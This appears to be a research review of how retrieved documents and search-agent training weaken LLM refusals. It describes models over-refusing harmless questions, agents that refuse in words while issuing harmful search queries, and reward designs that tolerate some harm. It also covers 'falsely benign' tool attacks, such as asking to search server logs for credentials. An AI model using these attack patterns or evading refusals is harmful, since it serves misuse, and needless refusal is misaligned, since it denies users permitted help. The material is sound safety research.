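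The three classifiers often disagreed about individual answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66 for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the answers about fraud and scams, compared with about 15% for the other two, probably because none of its four policies clearly covers fraud. It flagged more answers about chemical weapons than the other two did. The differences between conditions were still similar for all three classifiers, so these differences are more reliable than any single harm rate.

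Indira Saravanan and Fraser expected models that use documents well to leak more harmful information. Instead, when the answer was present, accuracy on harmless questions was negatively correlated with accuracy on harmful ones (−0.70). This correlation rests on only five models. A standard 95% interval runs from about −0.98 to +0.48, and removing Phi-4 weakens the correlation to −0.50. The models also differed little on the harmless questions, with accuracies between 82.4% and 91.9%. The result does not support the original hypothesis, but it is far too weak to show that more capable models are safer.

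### Inability and unwillingness

A model may refuse a harmful question because it is unwilling to help or because it can't find the answer in the retrieved documents. The second kind of refusal gives no protection once the retriever finds a document that contains the answer.

Phi-4 refused the same violent question for two different reasons. Without documents, it declined because the topic was inappropriate and unsafe, and it suggested contacting the authorities. With random documents, it replied that the documents were about gardening and didn't mention the subject.

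To count the two kinds of refusal, Indira Saravanan and Fraser had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort 4,065 refusals by reason. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common with same-topic documents and more common still with random ones. The sorting is approximate, since the model's labels matched those of each of two human annotators on about 85% of a sample, with a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73. Most disagreements concerned responses that the annotators did not consider refusals, such as an expression of regret about the lack of documents followed by useful information.

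The safe results with random documents are weak evidence about the models' safety training, because models also decline harmless questions when the documents are off-topic. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was instructed to answer only from the context. When given three true but off-topic passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. It answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without any context, so it knew many of the answers. An and colleagues found a similar pattern with Llama 3 8B, which answered 65.2% of harmless questions correctly with relevant passages and 0.3% with random ones.

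The answer-present condition is a better test of unwillingness, because the model can't truthfully claim that it lacks the information, at least when the article answers the question fully.

### Where the studies agree and disagree

Both studies find that the models that are safer without documents are mostly also the safer ones with documents. An and colleagues' ranking of the models from safest to least safe was much the same with and without retrieval, except for Gemma. In RAG-Safety-Bench, Phi-4 was the safest model both with and without documents, followed by Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen was the exception, as it was third safest without documents but least safe with documents that contained the answer or covered the same topic.

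*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) paired 1,543 risky instructions with web documents of about 5,400 words on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave safe answers to 94.0% of the instructions alone and 76.8% with the documents. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure fell from 74.2% to 13.4%, which took it from second to seventh among eight open models. The scoring exaggerates these drops because, with documents, an item counted as safe only if the model answered safely both when the instruction came before the document and when it came after. A model that was safe 60% of the time in each order, independently, would score 36%. But every model faced the same rule, so it does not easily explain why Llama fell so far in the ranking.

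The clearest disagreement is over whether harmless, related text weakens refusals. An and colleagues found this in most of their models, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser found it clearly in only one of five. Several differences in design could explain the gap:

- **The documents.** A same-topic document in RAG-Safety-Bench had to contribute nothing substantial to the answer. An and colleagues' judges looked only for unsafe answers, so some of their "safe" passages may have been partly useful.
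- **The questions.** RAG-Safety-Bench mostly asks for specific information from an article, and without that article a model can easily reply that the information is missing. Many of An and colleagues' prompts ask for a guide or a speech, which a model can write from loosely related material.
- **The models.** The two studies have no model version in common.
- **The judges.** An and colleagues used one safety classifier, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three.

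Lu and colleagues' results support the explanation based on questions. When given documents, models responded safely to 46.3% of question-answering tasks, but to less than 30% of tasks that asked them to write, brainstorm, summarise or rewrite. The instruction to use only the documents is a less likely explanation, because both studies used it and An and colleagues saw almost no change when they relaxed it.

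Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) provide evidence in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* that the choice of models matters too. They paired 320 HarmBench requests with real web pages and had GPT-4o score the responses of eight open models from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 1.80 without a page, 2.47 with the text of a relevant page in the prompt, and 2.66 when the model fetched the page with a tool, which is closer to how search agents work.

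Some of the pages opposed the harmful act, for example by warning against it, but even these raised the average score to 2.25 when the model fetched them. The score rose sharply for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 1.97 to 2.90, and slightly for Llama 3.1 8B, from 1.76 to 1.93, while it fell slightly for Gemma 3 12B, from 2.02 to 1.97. RAG-Safety-Bench tested the same three models and also found a clear effect of harmless, related text only for Qwen. Differences between models therefore probably explain part of the conflicting results.

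The effect was much smaller in several closed models. Opposing pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1 points, but they raised the scores of two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61. These models are now old, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

### Topic and length

Nawal and colleagues also tested whether any added text has the same effect as a relevant page. When they replaced the relevant pages with off-topic ones, the average score for fetched pages fell from 2.66 to 1.72, slightly below the score without a page. When the pages opposed the harmful act, the harmful details in the responses were often missing from the pages, so those details must have come from the model. Masking the topic-specific words in these pages restored refusals, even though the pages still opposed the act. These results are good evidence for the context explanation in the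 models that show the effect, but weaker evidence about a page's stance, because opposing and instructional pages also differ in length, source and wording.

The results conflict with *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which claims that the loss of safety is largely independent of what the model retrieves. Yu and colleagues varied the source, depth and accuracy of retrieval, but a retriever normally returns relevant text in all those cases, so their experiments could have missed the effect of relevance.

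It is less clear whether length has an effect of its own. Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude that long context alone does not make models unsafe, because the random documents led to the safest answers. But their random documents could be much shorter than the related ones. In the one example they print in full, the three random articles total about 8,300 characters and the three same-topic articles about 33,900.

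Lu and colleagues compared contexts of equal length made up of random words, irrelevant documents or relevant documents. All four models in this test were least safe with relevant documents. The two Llama 3.1 models, however, scored fairly similarly with all three kinds of text, and their safety kept falling as the context grew. Their safety scores were far higher without any context, so length does seem to matter for them. GPT-4o's safety, by contrast, dropped sharply with the first 500 words, which were the most relevant, and then hardly changed as the context grew.

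### Harmful passages and harmless questions

Retrieved text can also make models refuse harmless questions. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) combined harmless and harmful questions with three, five or seven passages, some or all of which could be harmful. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, while Qwen 1.5 7B refused 4.7%. In a related model, Llama 3 8B, harmless passages had little effect on refusals, but refusals rose steeply as more of the passages were harmful. The refusals were most common for questions about chemistry, followed by medicine and law.

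The models may have refused some of these questions because they could not answer them. The prompt told them to use only the passages, and a set made up entirely of harmful text may not contain the answer to a harmless question. Maskey and colleagues did not separate these refusals from those made for safety reasons, whereas RAG-Safety-Bench does.

Harmful documents can make a model worse at both refusing harmful questions and answering harmless ones. In RAG-Safety-Bench, Llama 3.1 8B passed on far more harmful information when it was given an article containing the answer. In Maskey and colleagues' test, the same model often refused harmless questions when harmful text accompanied them. A filter that removes harmful documents might help with both errors, but it would do little about the 82% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers that followed safe documents.

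Maskey and colleagues also changed the model's hidden states while it answered, shifting them towards the states it has when it answers harmless questions normally. This cut Llama's over-refusal from 53.4% to 4.3%. They state that the change preserved refusals of harmful questions, but they report figures only for over-refusal.

### Safety training with documents in the prompt

Neither An and colleagues nor Indira Saravanan and Fraser varied how the models were aligned, so their results can't show whether on-policy training would prevent the loss of refusals. Yu and colleagues found a decline in all the models they tested, which were aligned with methods including DPO, rejection sampling and reinforcement learning from human feedback. But those models also differ in size, pretraining and safety data, so this is not a controlled comparison of alignment methods.

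Fresh sampling may not be enough. On-policy training uses answers that the model generates during training, but the prompts usually still come from a prepared list. If no prompt on that list includes documents, the model practises refusing only questions without documents. A direct test would train copies of one model on fixed and fresh answers, with and without documents in the prompts, and compare the copies in the four conditions of RAG-Safety-Bench. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

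The closest study concerns the prompts. In *LongSafety*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built about 17,000 training examples averaging 40,900 tokens. The study is separate from Lu and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. Many of the examples pair a harmful or misleading question with harmless documents and a safe answer. The researchers compared models fine-tuned on these examples with models fine-tuned on the same questions and answers without documents, or on two ordinary safety datasets. Every run in the table also included an equal share of general long-document tasks. The scores show how often the model chose the safe response in a multiple-choice test with long documents.

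| Safety data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| BeaverTails | 46.4% | 50.8% |
| New examples without documents | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| New examples with documents | 54.5% | 63.7% |

Ordinary safety data helped little, which fits An and colleagues' suspicion that training on questions without documents does not carry over well. Most of the improvement came from the new questions and answers, and including documents in the training examples added another 4 to 5 points. Including them helped even more on short prompts designed to get around safety training, raising the safety score from 13.8% to 33.7% for Llama and from 14.7% to 35.7% for Qwen.

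The training was supervised and used fixed answers, so the study gives no evidence about preference pairs or on-policy sampling. Choosing a safe option from a list is also easier than writing a safe answer, and the documents were far longer than the five passages in An and colleagues' prompts. Huang and colleagues checked that the models kept their general abilities but did not test whether they had started to refuse harmless questions about documents.

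## Models trained to search

The safety examples that Huang, Liu and colleagues built had documents in the prompt and fixed answers. Search agents are models that decide when to look something up, and developers more often train them on fresh samples than on fixed answers. Throughout training, the model writes queries, reads the results and answers, and the reward usually measures correctness but not safety.

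### One training episode

Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained models in this way on factual questions. One question of this kind asks who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where Martín Ramírez Pech's party operates. An episode might run as follows:

1. The model works out what it needs to know and writes a query about Ramírez Pech.
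2. The search tool adds the top three passages to the context. They show that the party is Mexican.
3. The model writes a second query, about the 2018 election in Mexico, and reads the results.
4. It answers "Andrés Manuel López Obrador", and a program compares this with the reference answer.
5. PPO or GRPO uses the reward to adjust the probability of everything the model wrote. The loss skips the retrieved passages, since the model did not write them.

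A correct answer earns 1 point, or 0.8 if the format is faulty. A wrong answer earns at most 0.3, and only if a retrieved passage contained the correct answer.

This reward scores a refusal as a wrong answer. The training questions include no harmful requests, so training neither penalizes nor rewards refusing them. The model learns habits that help it answer trivia, such as repeating the question's wording in the query and searching again until it finds an answer. The same weights handle harmful requests, so the model can apply these habits to them too.

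The penalty for drifting from the reference model offers little protection. Yang and colleagues give it a weight of 0.001 in their main runs. In PPO, the log-ratio between the trained and reference models' probabilities for an answer would have to reach 200 before the penalty lowered the reward as much as a formatting mistake does. The penalty also applies only to the training questions, so it doesn't directly measure drift on harmful ones.

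### Safety devolution before any search training

Giving a model a search tool can weaken its refusals even without further training. Yu and colleagues first called this "safety devolution" and now call it "safety degradation". They tested each of five models without retrieval, with a Wikipedia tool and with web search. The table shows refusal rates on the unsafe XSTest prompts and on SafeArena, a set of harmful tasks for web agents.

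| Model | XSTest: none / Wikipedia / web | SafeArena: none / Wikipedia / web |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 96% / 68% / 55% | 90% / 62% / 67% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98% / 86% / 88% | 82% / 65% / 62% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98% / 79% / 78% | 88% / 63% / 61% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% / 81% / 79% | 86% / 57% / 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% / 85% / 89% | 75% / 68% / 57% |

Refusals sometimes fell with little loss of safety. With web search, Llama's refusal rate on XSTest fell by 10 percentage points, but its average safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.88 out of 5. Mistral's safety score on SafeArena fell more, from 4.16 to 3.25.

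Retrieval did improve Llama's average accuracy score, from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5 on Wikipedia questions and from 3.30 to 3.68 on web questions. The rate of over-refusal is unknown because Yu and colleagues scored Llama's answers to the harmless XSTest prompts for harmful content, not for refusals.

Their claim that the decline is largely independent of what the model retrieves is based on one model, Llama 3.2 3B, with three versions of the Wikipedia tool. Most of the decline appeared with a single retrieved document, and fetching ten documents in each of four rounds increased it only slightly. Better queries tripled the share of relevant documents found on a fact-checking test but did not increase the decline further. This is decent evidence that the number of documents and the accuracy of retrieval matter little, but it does not rule out the effect of relevance that Nawal and colleagues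 found.

Turning a model into a search agent also changes its instructions, which now tell it to search and then answer. Nawal and colleagues isolated one part of this change by varying when the model fetched a page. The average harm score on their five-point scale was 2.66 when the model fetched the page in response to the harmful request, and 2.44 when it had already fetched the same page in an earlier, harmless turn. They suggest that a model is less likely to refuse a request once it has begun to act on it. Search agents are exposed to this effect because they normally fetch pages after reading the request.

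Safety reminders helped some models more than others. On SafeArena, Llama's refusal rate fell from 82% without retrieval to 61% with one web tool, and a reminder brought it back to 82%. Mistral's rate was 86% without retrieval, but only 67% with the same tool and reminder. Larger model size also helped, but Gemma 3 27B's refusal rate still fell from 91% to 70% with the Wikipedia tool.

### What search training adds

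To find the effect of training itself, the comparison has to be between two models that both have the search tool. Yang and colleagues make it for Qwen 2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and for Llama 3.2 3B, using harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and two other sets. A judge model scored refusals, whole answers and individual queries from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. These are the results for two of the models in ordinary use, before and after training with PPO:

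| Model and search tool | Refusal | Answer safety | Query safety after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Wikipedia | 91.8 → 92.5 | 92.5 → 89.5 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, web | 95.8 → 91.1 | 95.0 → 91.0 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Wikipedia | 96.2 → 97.1 | 96.9 → 96.2 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, web | 98.8 → 97.2 | 97.2 → 96.2 | 37.5 |

The models mostly continued to refuse harmful requests after training. When asked how to launder money, the trained Qwen model declined and searched for the legal consequences instead. The low query scores are more worrying, especially Llama's, because they mean a model can refuse in words while searching for harmful material. The paper gives no query scores for the starting models in ordinary use, so training may not have caused the low scores.

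The damage was clearer under an adversarial condition that gets the model to search before it can refuse. The trained models then often made several harmful searches in a row, and their answers also became less safe. Yang and colleagues report that query safety for Qwen fell by up to 68.6% relative to the starting model. But that figure matches the trained model's own fall from 72.3 to 22.7 when the adversarial condition is added, which is a different comparison.

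The models also do badly in this condition before search training. Qwen's query safety is about 37 before training and afterwards averages about 30 across four versions of the attack. Llama's is between 22 and 28 before and about 18 afterwards. The comparison is rough because these averages may not cover exactly the same attacks, but it suggests that training made an existing weakness moderately worse. Checkpoints saved over 200 training steps also show query safety under attack falling as accuracy on factual questions rose.

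*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) measured harm without that adversarial condition. Its agents could search Wikipedia up to three times per question. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 7B. RRB mixes harmful requests from several benchmarks, and WildTeaming contains prompts written to get around safety training. Helpfulness is scored from 1 to 4, and only for the safe answers to StrongREJECT. HotpotQA contains factual questions that take more than one step to answer.

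| System | Harmful: RRB | Harmful: StrongREJECT | Harmful: WildTeaming | Helpfulness | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 16.2% | 14.3% | 81.7% | 2.15 | 19.7% |
| Search, no training | 29.1% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 2.19 | 28.1% |
| PPO, correctness only | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 2.24 | 38.3% |
| GRPO, correctness only | 23.0% | 20.0% | 78.8% | 1.96 | 39.7% |
| PPO, safety also rewarded | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 2.65 | 39.8% |
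| GRPO, safety also rewarded | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.59 | 40.1% |

Access to search raised harm on StrongREJECT by 13 points, and PPO raised it by another 9. PPO had a similar effect on a 3-billion-parameter model, raising its rate of harmful answers on the same test from 52.7% to 63.5%.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that training for correctness alone increases the risk, but their own GRPO run made the agent less harmful than before training on all three sets. It was still more harmful than the model without search on two of them. The GRPO recipe had a stronger penalty for drift and an extra term against likelihood displacement, either of which might have preserved refusals. The GRPO agent's safe answers were also less helpful, which could mean that more of them were bare refusals. Yang and colleagues found instead that GRPO harmed query safety more than PPO did, but they measured queries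 under attack. The choice of algorithm therefore doesn't predict the outcome by itself.

### Rewarding safety as well as correctness

The last two rows of the table show the results of training on a mixture of about 79,000 factual questions and 12,000 harmful prompts. Answers to factual questions earn the usual reward for correctness. For harmful prompts, a judge model labels each answer safe or unsafe. An unsafe answer scores −1.5, and a safe one scores from 1 to 4 depending on how helpful it is, so a refusal that explains the law or suggests a legal alternative can earn more than a bare refusal.

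This reward penalizes harm surprisingly little. Suppose one model always gives refusals rated 1, and another gives answers rated 4 half the time and unsafe answers the other half. The second model scores higher, averaging 1.25. Training evidently didn't produce a model like the second, since harmful answers fell to about 2% or less, but a developer using this reward with other data would have reason to check whether harmful answers fell there too.

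A second part of the reward scores each search query. A safe query receives a small bonus, and an unsafe one receives a penalty 3.5 times as large. Training applies the score at the end of each query, so the feedback is tied to that specific search and not just to the final answer. Without the query score, the PPO model's rate of harmful answers rose from 2.2% to 8.9% on RRB and from 0.2% to 5.8% on StrongREJECT.

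The query score seems to matter only because the model is also rewarded for helpfulness. When Zhan and colleagues removed both parts and rewarded only a safe final answer, harm stayed at 3.0% or less on all three sets. But helpfulness on StrongREJECT dropped to 1.61, and the model almost stopped searching on harmful prompts. Even the full method cut searches on StrongREJECT from 68.6% of prompts to 4.9%, which means much of its safety comes from not searching.

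Filters reduced harm only modestly in the PPO agent trained solely for correctness. On StrongREJECT, blocking unsafe queries lowered harm from 36.3% to 31.1%, and removing unsafe documents lowered it to 35.2%. Document filtering could be expected to have little effect, since An and colleagues found that most unsafe answers followed safe documents.

Three things limit the result. The same judge model supplied the training reward and the final harm scores, so the agents may have learned to give harmful answers that it fails to detect. The 3-billion-parameter agent remained much less safe, giving harmful answers to 15.0% of StrongREJECT prompts and 48.9% of WildTeaming prompts. The evaluation did not test for over-refusal, although every training prompt with a safety reward was harmful. *COMPASS* (2026), a later method for search agents, also objects that SafeSearch supervises queries but no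 other intermediate step.

Yang and colleagues tested a fix that needs no harmful prompts. They compared the starting model's hidden states to find a direction associated with harmful queries, then penalized the model whenever its query for an ordinary question pointed in that direction. Under attack, Qwen's query safety was 39.7, compared with 37.0 for the starting model, with little loss of accuracy. The fix undid the damage from search training, but the starting model was itself not safe under attack.

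### Research agents trained offline

Online training is slow and expensive for agents that use the live web. *OffSeeker* reports that 50 steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, with each step taking 20 to 30 minutes. The paper's 8-billion-parameter agent learned from 33,000 recorded research sessions and then from DPO on pairs of its own attempts. The paper puts the search cost of this training at zero, which excludes the live searches needed to record the sessions.

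DPO improved the agent on all six benchmarks, for example from 47.6% to 51.5% on GAIA, a test of general assistants. The agent scored higher than WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning, on three benchmarks and lower on three. Offline training can therefore produce a competitive small agent. This comparison can't show how much online training adds, because the two agents learned from different data. In the paper's comparison table, reinforcement learning raised another agent, WebSailor-v2, from 28.3% to 44.1% on a Chinese browsing test.

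None of the six benchmarks measures safety. The filters for the recorded sessions checked for tool errors, format, correctness and overall quality, and the judge ranked the attempts on logic, factual accuracy and the quality of the solution. This offline recipe did no more to encourage refusals than the online recipes that reward only correctness.

### Fresh samples without a safety reward

The best evidence here for on-policy training comes from models trained on tasks other than search. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) trained or collected six Qwen 2.5 models that had learned mathematics or programming from rewards for correctness. They report that these models stayed as safe or became safer on five sets of harmful prompts. However, half of the models had started without instruction tuning, so they probably had few refusals to lose. The fine-tuned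 models used for comparison had also learned from different data.

In their theory, the best policy under a correctness reward reweights the starting model's ways of answering by the formula from which DPO is derived, with the success rate as the reward. This leaves average safety unchanged if success and safety are statistically independent, but lowers it if they conflict. For example, if the starting model is equally likely to use an unsafe approach that always succeeds or a safe one that always fails, the best policy with β = 1 uses the unsafe approach 73% of the time, up from 50%.

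Independence is plausible for algebra but less so for search, because a query that copies the question tends to find the answer. If the question is harmful, the copied query is harmful too. The theory also treats each prompt separately, so a reward that never applies to harmful prompts can't change how the model handles them. But a real network shares its weights across prompts, so habits learned on trivia could carry over to harmful requests in the experiments of Yang and colleagues.

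On-policy sampling doesn't reliably improve safety when the reward leaves safety out. When trained only for correctness, search agents became somewhat safer in one GRPO run, stayed about the same in ordinary use in tests by Yang and colleagues, and became more harmful under PPO. Adding harmful prompts and a safety reward made a far larger difference than any of these, with sampling on-policy throughout. Shenfeld and colleagues' work on forgetting suggests that fresh samples may still do less damage than fixed ones, but none of these search studies includes offline training for comparison. A direct comparison would train two copies of the same model on the same questions, one with DPO on a fixed batch of the model's own attempts and the other online, with both judged only for correctness. Both agents would then need testing on harmful requests and on harmless ones that resemble them.

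## Retrieving preference examples at answering time

Retrieval can give a model guidance on how to answer as well as information. *Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs* (Halloran, 2026) proposes RAG-Pref, which retrieves examples of good and bad answers and adds them to the prompt. These examples can come from the same preference pairs that DPO trains on, so developers can use RAG-Pref instead of training or in addition to it. Halloran calls this form of inference-time alignment "online".

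### How RAG-Pref works

The developer first splits a set of preference pairs into a store of chosen answers and a store of rejected ones, and computes an embedding for every answer. When a request arrives, the system takes four steps:

1. It turns the request into an embedding too.
2. It finds the chosen answers closest to the request and, separately, the closest rejected answers.
3. It puts both groups into the prompt, with an instruction to follow the chosen examples closely and avoid answering like the rejected ones.
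4. The model writes its answer in the usual way.

Halloran retrieved two answers from each store in the refusal experiments and eight from each in general chat. Halloran searched each store separately, so the retrieved answers may come from different pairs. A refusal written for one request can appear next to a harmful answer to another, whereas DPO always compares two answers to the same prompt.

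Halloran's version of ordinary RAG retrieves only preferred examples and tells the model to imitate them. RAG-Pref also retrieves examples for the model to avoid. Neither method changes how the model chooses tokens, and a developer who discovers a new kind of attack can add examples of it without retraining.

### How OPAD changes token probabilities

Halloran's main comparison is with OPAD, which uses a written principle instead of examples. In *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed that models often follow such principles only partly. OPAD therefore has the model predict each token twice, once with the principle in the prompt and once without, and amplifies the difference between the two predictions.

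Let p₁ be a token's probability with the principle and p₀ its probability without. OPAD makes the token's new probability proportional to

p₁ · ( p₁ / p₀ )^(1/β).

This applies the exact solution from which DPO is derived to one token at a time, with the log-ratio of the two predictions as the reward. The published reward also includes the log-ratio for the previous token, which cancels because it is the same for every candidate.

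Suppose a model begins its answer with a refusal 30% of the time without the principle and 60% with it. OPAD raises the 60% to 84% with β = 1, and to 74% with β = 2. OPAD changes nothing if the principle has no effect on the model's predictions, and it lowers the chance of refusal further if the principle already lowers it.

GPT-4 Turbo compared OPAD's answers to HH-RLHF prompts with those Mistral 7B gave when the principle was simply placed in its prompt. It preferred OPAD's answers in 38.3% of cases and the prompted model's in 22.3%. With Llama 3.1 8B, which already had extensive preference training, another judge model preferred OPAD by only 19.5% to 16.5%. These comparisons don't report refusals separately. Zhu and colleagues also found that applying a principle too strongly makes answers worse. In a test of personalised answers, OPAD with β = 0.5 lost more comparisons than it won, and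 they warn that strict adherence to a principle can make answers formulaic.

### Harmful requests in friendly language

Halloran tested refusals on models that can use tools through the model context protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to software and data. The harmful requests, which Halloran calls "falsely benign attacks", contain no threatening or suspicious phrases. In one, the user casually asks to look through a server's logs because they might contain hints about credentials.

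GPT-4o produced the requests from a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, keeping only attacks that seemed feasible with ten file-handling tools. This gave 1,150 harmful requests, 115 of them for testing. The other 1,035, together with 1,035 harmless requests, supplied the training pairs for DPO and SafeDPO and the examples for RAG-Pref. The table shows the average refusal rate on the test requests, with ten answers to each.

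| Model | Starting model | DPO | SafeDPO | OPAD | RAG-Pref | DPO + RAG-Pref | SafeDPO + RAG-Pref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32% | 45% | 47% | Incompatible | 63% | 74% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 43% | 45% | 43% | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15% | 31% | 40% | 59% | 28% | 58% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14% | 15% | 13% | 44% | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16% | 18% | 19% | 41% | 64% | 68% | 64% |

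RAG-Pref raised refusals on every model, and on four of the five it did far better alone than either kind of training. The gap was clearest on Llama 3.1 8B, where DPO added 8 points and RAG-Pref added 60. A test of 115 requests can have a standard error of almost 5 points, so chance could explain the smaller differences in the table but not a gain of 60 points.

Llama 3.2 1B needed both training and retrieval. RAG-Pref alone brought it to only 28%, compared with 59% for OPAD, but adding RAG-Pref after SafeDPO brought it to 88%. The retrieved examples came from the training data, so the trained model had already seen them. In an earlier paper, *MCP Safety Training*, Halloran suggests that they remind the model of what it learned. That could explain the Llama result, but training before retrieval made no difference to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which stayed at 59%.

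OPAD helped Llama 3.2 1B far more than Llama 3.1 8B, and combining it with SafeDPO on the larger model lowered refusals from 45% to 37%. Zhu and colleagues also found that the larger, more capable Llama gained less from having the principle exaggerated, though the comparison covers only two models.

Strict refusal rates, which count a request as refused only if all ten answers are refusals, were lower than the average rates. For Llama 3.1 8B with both DPO and RAG-Pref, *MCP Safety Training* reports an average refusal rate of 97% and a strict rate of 79.8%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with RAG-Pref alone, the average was 64.3% and the strict rate 19.3%. If every request had the same 64.3% chance of refusal at each try, only about 1% would be refused all ten times. RAG-Pref must therefore protect this model much better against some requests than others.

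The stored and test requests also came from the same catalogue and the same GPT-4o procedure. Many test requests may have closely resembled the retrieved examples, which would make the task easier than recognising a new kind of attack. In *RAG-Safe*, a study of retrieval for content moderation, Salinas-Medina and Liu (2026) guarded against this overlap by splitting the original samples into training and test sets before assigning paraphrases, so that every paraphrase stayed with its original. Halloran did not test RAG-Pref on attacks from another source or against adversaries who adapt their requests to the defence, and no independent group seems to have tested it.

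### Why training achieved so little

The DPO results look surprisingly poor, and one possible explanation is the choice of training pairs. For a harmful request, the chosen answer was a fixed refusal and the rejected answer was the sequence of tool calls that would carry out the attack. But the models often complied in conversational language. When asked for the server logs, the small Llama said it would be happy to help, both before and after DPO. No training pair contains that reply, so training can make the tool calls much less probable without changing it.

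The pairs were also off-policy. Sampling from the model would have produced its friendly offers of help, which a judge could have marked as worse than a refusal. Halloran did not try on-policy training, such as iterative DPO, PPO or GRPO, on the refusal task. RAG-Pref's large advantage is therefore over training on one particular set of fixed pairs.

The earlier paper concludes that models based on GRPO learn to refuse extremely poorly. This is not evidence against on-policy safety training, because all of these models were trained to refuse with DPO. Before that, Halloran had used GRPO to teach two of them mathematics, and the others had been distilled from a reasoning model.

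The training settings may also have held DPO back. Halloran used a form of LoRA with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is more usual when training all the weights. Two further tests make it less likely that the settings explain the whole gap. The training loss for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B converged quickly, and extending training to 90 passes through the data did not greatly increase strict refusals. On Llama 3.2 1B, none of nine alternative losses did better than standard DPO. These results fit the gap Tang and colleagues observed between how well models rank responses and how well they write them.

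Every harmful request in this experiment already had a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, so SafeDPO's rules for swapping and dropping pairs would change nothing. Its only difference from DPO here was the margin. The experiment therefore doesn't test SafeDPO on the mixed pairs Kim and colleagues designed it for.

### Harmless requests and the choice of judge

A file-handling model constantly receives harmless requests that use the same tools as the attacks, so over-refusal is a risk. The 2026 paper doesn't report how often models refused such requests, but Halloran tested 171 of them in *MCP Safety Training*. Every model accepted nearly all of them across all ten answers, with or without DPO and RAG-Pref.

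That result is weaker than it looks because of how Halloran selected the judge. One requirement was that the judge label every answer to the harmless test requests as an acceptance. Several existing judges labelled some of these answers as refusals, and Halloran treated those labels as mistakes. They may well have been mistakes, but if a judge was chosen because it found no refusals in a set of answers, its labels aren't independent evidence that the set contains none.

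The training data did little to prevent over-refusal either. For harmless requests, the rejected answer used the opposite tool, such as writing a file instead of reading it. No pair had a helpful answer as the preferred response and a refusal as the rejected one, so the model learned from the data which tool to use but not when to help.

In the 2026 paper, Halloran counted an answer to a harmful request as a refusal if either of two classifiers labelled it as one. The second classifier, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, was also one of the five models tested. Accepting either label tends to raise all the refusal rates, though it doesn't obviously favour RAG-Pref over the other methods. Halloran also did not run the attacks, so an answer that wasn't a refusal would not necessarily have caused harm.

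### Cost

Halloran measured costs on the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using one graphics processor:

| Method | Preparation or training | Answering the test requests | Memory per item in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 13.3 hours | 1.4 hours | 1.3 GB |
| RAG-Pref | About 6 seconds | 1.8 hours | 1.7 GB |
| OPAD | None | 5.4 hours | 7.2 GB |

RAG-Pref avoids nearly all the training time but makes every answer slower, mainly because the model has a longer prompt to read. Each run through the test requests takes an extra 0.4 hours, so after about 33 runs the added time would exceed the time spent on DPO. RAG-Pref is therefore quick to try and to update, but a busy service could eventually save time by training instead, if training worked as well.

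The extra time and memory OPAD needs depend on the implementation. Zhu and colleagues found that it roughly doubled the time per token, as expected from making two predictions, and used no more memory than ordinary generation. Halloran rewrote their code to process many requests at once and found much larger increases in both time and memory.

### General preferences

Halloran also tested whether retrieved examples improve ordinary answers, using versions of Llama 3 8B and preference pairs from UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. RTO trains models with token-level rewards.

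| Training before retrieval | No retrieval | Ordinary RAG | RAG-Pref | OPAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 14.2% | 13.3% | 14.5% | 2.3% |
| DPO | 14.5% | 21.8% | 24.8% | 7.6% |
| PPO | 18.3% | 27.8% | 28.6% | 10.2% |
| SimPO | 16.9% | 19.7% | 23.2% | 8.4% |
| RTO | 36.2% | 36.6% | 37.5% | 10.7% |

RAG-Pref did best on all five models. On average, ordinary retrieval of preferred answers accounted for most of its gain, adding 3.8 points, and including rejected answers added another 1.9. RAG-Pref added just over 10 points for both DPO and PPO, so the gain did not depend on whether the earlier training had used fresh samples.

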